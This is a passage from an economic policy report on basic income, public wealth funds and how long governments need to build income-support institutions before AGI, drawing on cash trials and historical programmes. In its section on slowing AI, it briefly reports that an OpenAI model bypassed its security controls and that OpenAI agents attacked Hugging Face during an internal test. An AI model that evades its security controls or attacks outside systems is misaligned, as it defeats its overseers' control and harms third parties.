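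How soon this becomes possible depends on growth. At 3.5% a year, the median economist's forecast for 2050 if AI progress is rapid, output would take 47 years to rise fivefold. It would take 31 years at the AI experts' forecast of 5.3%, and about six years at an explosive 30%. If job losses came well before the growth, the government would face something closer to today's cost with a smaller tax base.

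Paying for the programme from a public fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would mean transferring $81 trillion to the fund, or roughly 45% of US households' net worth. If wealth also rose fivefold, the share would be about 9%.

### Trials of cash payments

The best-known evidence on unconditional payments comes from two randomised trials and from Alaska, which pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue.

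| | OpenResearch trial, United States | Basic income trial, Germany | Alaska's dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 1,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois | 122 people aged 21 to 40, living alone on low to middle incomes | Nearly every resident, including children |
| Payment | $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020 | €1,200 a month for three years from mid-2021 | Yearly since 1982, often between $1,000 and $2,000 |
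| Comparison group | 2,000 similar people who received $50 a month | About 1,600 similar people who received no basic income | A weighted mix of other US states |
| Work | 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week; labour force participation 2 points lower | No clear change in employment; about 40 hours a week in both groups | No change in employment; part-time work up 1.8 points |
| Spending | $310 more a month, with the largest increases for food, rent and transport | Recipients saved a large part of the money | About a quarter spent on everyday goods and services within three months |
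| Health | Less stress at first, no measurable gain in physical health | Better mental health and greater satisfaction with life | Slightly heavier newborn babies |

Eva Vivalt and colleagues analysed a cash trial run by OpenResearch, a non-profit that Altman helped to fund. They reported in 2024 that recipients' income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 a year lower than the control group's, or about 13 cents less for each extra dollar they received. Recipients' partners also worked less. A later version of the paper put the fall in recipients' labour force participation at nearly four percentage points. In a companion paper, Sarah Miller and colleagues found that recipients' stress and access to food improved at first, but these gains faded after the first year. Recipients used more medical care, but neither surveys nor blood tests showed better physical health.

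The German result looks more favourable to a basic income, but the trial was much smaller. With 122 recipients, a difference of about five percentage points in employment could arise by chance, so the trial could easily have missed an effect as large as the American one. It also excluded couples and parents, who may be more likely to give up some paid work.

Alaska's dividend is universal and permanent, like a real basic income, but it is far too small to live on. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, who studied its effect on work, suggest that spending from the dividend created enough local jobs to offset any wish to work less. That offset would be less likely if machines produced most of what people bought.

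Growiec and colleagues conclude from the wider research that a basic income does little harm to employment and has some benefit for well-being and financial security. They also note that no country has permanently introduced one. The evidence is good enough to reject the fear that most people would stop working if they received an extra $1,000 a month, but it is much less informative about people who have no work.

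### A permanent income without a job

Temporary trials probably understate how much less people would work if the payments were permanent, since someone who leaves a job because of a three-year payment will soon have to find another. Lottery winners offer a rough check. David Cesarini and colleagues found that Swedish winners reduced their yearly earnings by about 1.1% of the prize. A promise of $12,000 a year for 40 years is worth about $277,000 today at 3% interest, so the same response would reduce earnings by about $3,000 a year, twice the fall in the US trial.

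A trial in Kenya tested whether the length of the promise affects what people do. The charity GiveDirectly offered adults in some villages about $22.50 a month for two years, and adults in others the same monthly amount for 12 years. After two years, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found no overall fall in work in either group. People with the longer promise had started more businesses, although both groups had received the same amount by then. A secure income can change people's plans in ways that a short trial misses. Starting a business is a sensible use of money in a poor village with few shops, but it may not be in an economy where machines can run every business better.

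Small trials also don't affect prices. A thousand recipients in two large states can't push up rents, but payments to every adult could do so wherever housing is scarce. The money in these trials also came from outside the local economy, so they don't show the effects of the taxes needed to fund universal payments.

The trials provide the least evidence about losing work altogether. Most recipients in the United States and Germany had jobs and added the payment to their wages. A trial among Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh is more relevant, because few of them had any other chance to work. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues gave some refugees a simple paid task and others a similar amount of cash without work. The workers' mental health improved much more, and 66% were willing to keep working for a time without pay. The trial lasted only two months, and life in a refugee camp is very different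 from life in a rich society with plenty of leisure, but the result suggests that cash may not replace everything people get from a job.

### Whether people could keep their share

A basic income would be no more secure than people's influence over the government that paid it. The online essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that replaces labour would weaken society's incentives to care about people and entrench those who already have power. Governments today benefit from a healthy and educated population because workers run the economy and pay taxes. If machines supplied the output and the revenue, a government would lose much less by neglecting people.

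Trammell and Ho set out a historical version of this argument. Democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps because factories needed workers who lived close together and could read, which also made it easier for them to strike. Strikes work because employers lose output. People whose work nobody needs can't threaten employers with that loss, but they could if they owned machines and could switch them off.

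Trammell and Ho think this argument may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, above all the elderly. These payments can last because a rich person who stops paying taxes faces punishment from a system that other taxpayers still fund. The comparison with pensions is only partly reassuring, because workers support pensions knowing that they will grow old, while few owners of robots would expect to become poor. But people without much capital would be a far larger group of voters than pensioners are now, and they could outvote the owners as long as elections still decided policy.

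Governments can cut even a popular payment to voters. In 2016, during a budget crisis, Alaska's governor cut the state's dividend roughly in half, to about $1,000, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision the following year. Alaskans still received a dividend, and most also had wages. People who lived entirely on such a payment would have more to lose from a cut and more reason to fight it.

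Gains that AI companies volunteer are even less secure, because a company can withdraw an offer when profits fall or its managers change. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, Hall (2026) doubts that the companies' plans for redistribution can work at all. He argues that people affected by economic change usually have to extract a social contract from the powerful, and that the public has not yet decided what it wants. He also expects voters who feel shut out of a boom to be furious, and thinks they may prevent it. He says AI companies would help more by providing data on AI use and job losses, and measures that start automatically when job losses reach a set level. The people affected could then negotiate their own bargain with good information.

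A company could partly answer this objection by giving shares to a public fund now. It couldn't simply take the shares back, whereas a promise to share future profits costs it nothing until the profits arrive. Even shares aren't completely safe, because governments can change property law and controlling owners can find ways to dilute other people's holdings. Hall's prediction about angry voters also suggests that people have considerable power now, while companies still need workers, customers and permission to build. People would probably get better terms by demanding a share of ownership now than by waiting until machines do most of the work.

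## How long economic institutions take to build, and how much time is left

Whatever terms people bargain for, a government must pass a law, find the money and set up a way to send it out before anyone gets paid. Most of the programmes below took between two and thirteen years from formal proposal to first payment or deposit. Emergency payments in 2020 took about a month.

### From proposal to first payment

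| Institution | Formal proposal | Law | First money | Time from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Social Security pensions | June 1934 | August 1935 | January 1940 (monthly benefits) | 5½ years |
| Norway's oil fund | 1983 | 1990 | 1996 (first deposit) | 13 years |
| Alaska's fund and dividend | 1976 | 1976 (fund), 1980 (dividend) | 1977 (first deposit), 1982 (first dividend) | 6 years to the dividend |
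| Britain's Universal Credit | November 2010 | March 2012 | Spring 2013 (a few areas) | 2½ years |
| Global minimum corporate tax | Early 2019 | From late 2022 | June 2026 (first returns due) | 7½ years |
| US pandemic payments | March 2020 | March 2020 | April 2020 | About 4 weeks |

President Franklin Roosevelt announced his plan for Social Security in a message to Congress on 8 June 1934, according to the Social Security Administration's *Economic Security*, and signed the law 14 months later. *The Problem of Economic Security* explains that the law scheduled payroll taxes to start in 1937 and monthly benefits in 1942, so that workers would contribute first. In 1939, Congress brought the start of benefits forward from 1942 to 1940, which shows that part of the delay was a choice.

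The rest was practical, because the government had no record of what each worker earned. AARP's *Key Moments in the History of Social Security* describes how post offices handed out the first cards in November 1936, when the new agency had hardly any local offices. The agency moved into a former Coca-Cola bottling plant in Baltimore because no building in Washington had room for its files. Poor old people got help sooner, through state old-age assistance that the same law funded with grants from early 1936.

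Norway did not hurry to set up its oil fund. Oil was discovered in 1969, an expert committee proposed a fund in 1983 and the law establishing it followed in 1990, according to SDG16+. The fund then stood empty for six years because the government had no budget surplus to put into it. Norges Bank Investment Management's *The history* puts the first transfer, in 1996, at about 2 billion kroner. The government did not take out more than it put in until 2016, 33 years after the proposal.

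Alaska moved faster because it already had oil money and Alaskans regretted spending the first $900 million of it. Voters approved the Permanent Fund in November 1976, and the state made a deposit within four months. The dividend took longer. Its first version would have paid more to people who had lived in Alaska longer, but the US Supreme Court struck it down in June 1982. The state had an equal payment ready and sent out the first $1,000 cheques that month.

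Universal Credit, which merged six British benefits into one, started quickly in a few areas but then had software problems. The government planned to finish moving everyone over by 2017 but later moved the deadline to March 2026, more than 15 years after the proposal. The global minimum corporate tax needed agreement among more than 130 countries, which settled on a 15% rate in 2021. In January 2026, months before the first returns were due, they agreed to exempt US multinationals from its main rules.

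The table includes only programmes that eventually started. In 1969, President Richard Nixon proposed a guaranteed minimum income for families with children, which the House of Representatives passed in 1970 but the Senate never did. The expected wait for a new programme is therefore longer than the wait for the programmes in the table.

### Why the pandemic payments took a month

In March 2020, the US Congress took eight days to pass a relief law that included $1,200 for most adults and $500 for each child. The first deposits arrived about two weeks after President Trump signed it. The tax agency already had bank details for tens of millions of households, so it did not need a new register. Congress borrowed the money, which avoided an argument about taxes. The Senate passed the law 96 to 0 because millions of people were losing their jobs at once for a reason nobody disputed.

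Britain was able to expand income support quickly because it had spent years building the systems to deliver it. Its scheme to pay 80% of furloughed workers' wages opened a month after the government announced it, using payroll records that employers already sent to the tax authority. Universal Credit took nearly a million claims in two weeks, and ministers raised payments by £20 a week almost immediately. They said the same change would take months on the computer systems behind the older benefits.

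Many American states had not done such work. Their unemployment systems were too old to calculate a percentage of each person's former wage, so Congress added a flat $600 a week, which gave most recipients more than they had earned at work. The US Government Accountability Office later estimated fraud in pandemic unemployment benefits at $100 billion to $135 billion.

Governments could reuse the payment systems if AI replaced a lot of work, but borrowing and agreement would be harder to repeat. Borrowing suits temporary losses. Five years of the $12,000 basic income described earlier would add about $16.2 trillion to the national debt before interest, or half of current annual output. If output grew 30% a year during that time, the same debt would end up below 14% of annual output. A government could borrow through the transition if explosive growth came quickly, but not if job losses came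 first and growth stayed ordinary.

Agreement could be harder to reach if AI removes jobs gradually, because people would argue about the cause. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, already calls the idea that AI will destroy jobs complete nonsense, according to Antena 3's Romanian news report *Război între Anthropic și Nvidia pe tema AI*.

Payments that start quickly can also end quickly. In March 2021, Congress turned the child tax credit into monthly payments, which began four months later. They ended that December because Congress did not renew them. Emergency payments can prevent hardship for a while, but they don't give people the secure claim that abundance requires.

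### What governments have in place in December 2026

No large country appears to have enacted a lasting income for people whose work AI replaces. The Marshall Islands comes closest to a national basic income. In late 2025, it began paying residents about $200 a quarter from a trust fund that the United States helped finance. The payments are meant to help with the cost of living, and at about $800 a year they are far too small to live on.

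The United States has enacted a small version of universal capital, also without AI in mind. A tax law of July 2025 gives every American child born from 2025 to 2028 an investment account with $1,000 of federal money. At a return of 7% a year, that grows to about $3,400 by age 18. Britain started a similar program in 2005 but stopped paying into newborns' accounts in 2011 to save money.

Unemployment insurance, which normally lasts up to 26 weeks, is still the main American protection for people who lose their jobs. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes four bills before Congress by October 2026. The fifth proposal in the table comes from Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who was running for Congress, and appears in Semafor's *Debatable*.

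| Proposal | Sponsors | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Ron Wyden | Unemployment benefits for 52 weeks if unemployment reaches 8.5%, plus retraining |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Mark Kelly | A 5% tax on digital advertising, a tax on AI use and a 50% tax on excess profits, to pay for retraining and other measures |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee, Sara Jacobs | A tax on tokens that rises with unemployment, to pay for new jobs |
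| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Mark Warner, Josh Hawley | Large companies and federal agencies must report layoffs caused by AI |
| AI Dividend | Alex Bores | Direct payments that start automatically, funded by a token tax and public stakes in AI companies |

Only the layoff-reporting bill has sponsors from both parties in the Senate, and it would not pay anyone. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the new Congress.

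Wyden's trigger may also miss the kind of job loss that AI causes. US unemployment was 4.3% when Semafor published its debate, so about seven million more people would have to be looking for work before it reached 8.5%. People who give up looking don't count as unemployed, so the fall in labour force participation that economists forecast for rapid AI progress could happen without setting off the trigger. A trigger based on the share of adults with jobs, adjusted for age, would work better.

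Ryan Bourne of the libertarian Cato Institute told Semafor that it is fruitless to debate a benefit the country can't afford for a jobs crisis nobody has seen. He estimates that $1,000 a month for every American would cost $3.7 trillion a year, half the federal budget. This is a good objection to starting such payments today, but a weak one to a programme whose payments begin automatically if the crisis comes, since it would cost very little otherwise.

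Other governments have mostly discussed policies rather than enacted them. In January 2026, the British investment minister, Jason Stockwood, said that people in government were discussing some form of basic income for workers in industries that AI displaces. The AI companies' written proposals go further. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei supports first better employment statistics, then insurance against falls in wages and tax incentives to keep staff, and finally long-term income support if demand for labour falls permanently.

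The only payments aimed specifically at people who have lost work to AI seem to be private and tiny. Thubron's *$1,000-a-month basic income program launches for workers displaced by AI* describes a charity scheme for 25 to 50 people. Its initial $300,000 would pay 25 of them for a year.

### Lead times against the forecast dates

AGI would not eliminate wages immediately, so governments have until AI has spread through the economy to build the institutions. The table's slow case uses Scott Alexander's estimate that AI would take ten years to spread through knowledge work, and its fast case assumes three years. The table also assumes that governments make formal proposals in January 2027 and that the new institutions then take as long to build as the earlier programmes did.

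"Yes" means the institution would be ready within three years of AGI. "If slow" means it would be ready only if AI takes ten years to spread. "No" means it would be late even then.

| Institution and its model | Ready by | AGI in 2027 | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2032 | AGI in 2042 | AGI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency payments (US, 2020) | Early 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
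| New benefit in a few areas (Universal Credit's launch) | 2029 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| National benefit with its own tax (Social Security) | 2032 | If slow | If slow | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public dividend (Alaska) | 2033 | If slow | If slow | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| International tax (minimum corporate tax) | 2034 | If slow | If slow | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First deposit in a public fund (Norway) | 2040 | No | No | If slow | Yes | Yes |
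| Complete new welfare system (Universal Credit) | 2042 | No | No | If slow | Yes | Yes |
| Fund that the government can draw on (Norway) | 2060 | No | No | No | No | If slow |

These dates correspond roughly to the AI Futures Project's forecast (2027), Legg's even-odds forecast and the easier Metaculus question (2028), the harder Metaculus question (2032), the AI Impacts survey (2042) and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts (2050). The forecasts are for different kinds of AI. The 2042 date is for machines that can do physical tasks and cost less than people, so the lag after it could be shorter than after the others.

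The lead times are also less fixed than the table suggests. Norway waited for a surplus before paying into its fund, but a government could give a new fund shares it already owns, or take shares from companies as a tax. The first deposit can then follow within months, as it did in Alaska. With modern records, registering workers would take less time than it did for Social Security. An international tax is harder to speed up, because each government has to agree and then change its own law.

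If AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028 and spreads quickly, most people's only protection will be what governments can pay through existing systems. If it arrives in 2032, governments will have time to build almost any of these institutions except a large public fund, but only if they start immediately. A government that waited until 2030 to propose a national benefit would have it ready in 2035, which is the deadline if AGI spreads quickly.

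The 2027 date remains in dispute. Mother Jones reports that two weeks later OpenAI published richer data than METR's and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, on a measure similar to METR's main one. Even forecasters who expect early dates are very unsure. In August, Lifland and colleagues published 80% ranges for the arrival of the Automated Coder, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Any single date in that range that a government prepared for would probably be wrong.

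### Gaining time by slowing AI

The other way to be ready is to delay AGI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down for "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used the time to make AI safer. He adds that the delay would give society more time for public debate. His plan starts with independent evaluators inside each company, then adds common limits among companies in democratic countries, and ends with an agreement that includes countries such as China.

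A two-year delay in AGI would help with some institutions. If AGI arrived in 2029 instead of 2027 and then took three years to spread, a national benefit modelled on Social Security would be ready about on time, in 2032. A dividend or an international tax would still be late. A one-year delay would hardly be enough to pass a law, since Roosevelt needed 14 months to pass Social Security even with a supportive Congress.

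The delays so far are much shorter. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January 2027. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) says the training delay will last at least six weeks, but smaller research projects will continue, so Anthropic will make up some of the lost time. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer, and stopped training its most capable models in September after one of them bypassed its security controls.

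Those pauses were meant for safety, not to give governments time to reform taxes and benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposes five principles for legislation, none of which concerns wages: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Existing models also stay on sale during a pause in training, so companies can keep using them to replace workers.

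The AI Futures Project recommends, but does not predict, a much longer delay. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the US and Chinese governments act together to postpone superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. Even with this delay, the economy changes long before 2040. By the mid-2030s, just 8% of Americans still have a paid job, and each year's output is about twice the previous year's. Governments would have about eight years to replace wages as most people's income. Judging by past lead times, that is long enough to set up a national benefit, a dividend and an international tax, but not a complete new welfare system.

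Critics who replied to the announcement doubted that the delay would hold. One expected researchers to find an algorithm efficient enough to run on ordinary hardware, which would make controls on large data centres useless. Another pointed out that if both governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it in secret. A third proposed restricting the supply of chips more tightly, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years by itself. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project accepts that domestic regulation may have to come before an international agreement, although the agreement comes first in its scenario.

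#### Objections from Trump, Huang and others

Trump rejects any slowdown because he thinks it would hand the lead to China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in September, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, and he called the fears of AI companies a hoax. His argument has some force against a long slowdown by the United States alone, but much less against a verified agreement binding both countries. No such agreement exists. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks, but set no limits on development.

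Just after Amodei spoke, Huang told the same industry audience to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). He thinks that, instead of new rules, companies should just hold back products until they are sure the products are safe. That would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face in July, because they did so during an internal test. Huang is also not neutral, since a slowdown would hurt Nvidia's chip sales. But his opponents have interests too. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, suspects the leading companies want rules that would keep out newer competitors.

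Sacks also told companies frightened of their own models to slow down without asking permission. Anthropic did so in November. Amodei considers this inadequate, because a company that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't. The investor Gene Munster agrees that competition is decisive, but he expects companies to slow from "200 mph" to 195 at most, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs*. The pauses of 2026 support him so far. A six-week pause is about 2% of the time between Roosevelt's message and the first monthly pension.

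A slowdown would also delay medicines and any growth AI brings, which is one reason Amodei calls a complete pause undesirable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would still oppose an indefinite pause if every country took part. His answer would separate his worry about China from his belief that the benefits justify the risk. Governments can't plan on any delay until they know which companies and countries would accept it.

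### Preparation that pays under early and late dates

Some measures are worth taking whichever forecast is right. A register that lets the government pay every adult, including people who file no tax return, would be essential if AGI came in 2028, and would still be useful in every recession before AGI if it came in 2050. Replacing old unemployment benefit systems has the same advantage, as Britain found in 2020.

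Governments could also pass a law now that would start payments automatically when a trigger is met. Lawmakers could then settle the size of the payments, the trigger and the funding before a crisis, while they have time to debate. The trigger should be a fall in employment or in the labour share. Such a law needs good data, which makes the Warner–Hawley reporting bill more valuable than its modest aims suggest. But companies may not know or admit that AI caused a layoff, so payroll records would be a better basis for payments than company reports.

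Negotiations on taxing mobile capital should start early because they take longest. Meanwhile, a country could pass a tax on unusually high profits, which would raise little today but much more if AI companies' profits rise sharply. The tax would cost almost nothing if those profits never come.

A public fund is most useful if AGI arrives late. The table assumes that the United States saves 1% of its output each year from 2027, that the fund earns 5% a year after inflation, and that the economy grows 2% a year. It shows what the fund could pay if it then distributed 4% of its value each year, scaled to the size of today's economy.

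| Saving until the end of | Fund as a share of annual output | Yearly payment per adult |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1% | $47 |
| 2032 | 6.5% | $310 |
| 2042 | 20% | $950 |
| 2050 | 34% | $1,620 |

With ordinary returns, one year of saving would pay $47 per adult, which would be almost no help to anyone who lost their job in 2028. But the fund would hold shares, which would gain the most in a future where wages collapse. If its income rose 24-fold, as capital income did in the earlier example of a tenfold rise in output, the payment would be about $1,100. So starting early is worthwhile even for people who expect AGI very soon, provided the fund buys shares before their prices reflect that future.

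Starting a full basic income now would be a poor hedge by comparison. It would cost about a tenth of output every year, and if AGI came in 2050, the country would have spent 23 years paying for a programme designed for an economy that did not yet exist. Large retraining programmes carry the opposite risk, because they are useful only if AI spreads slowly.
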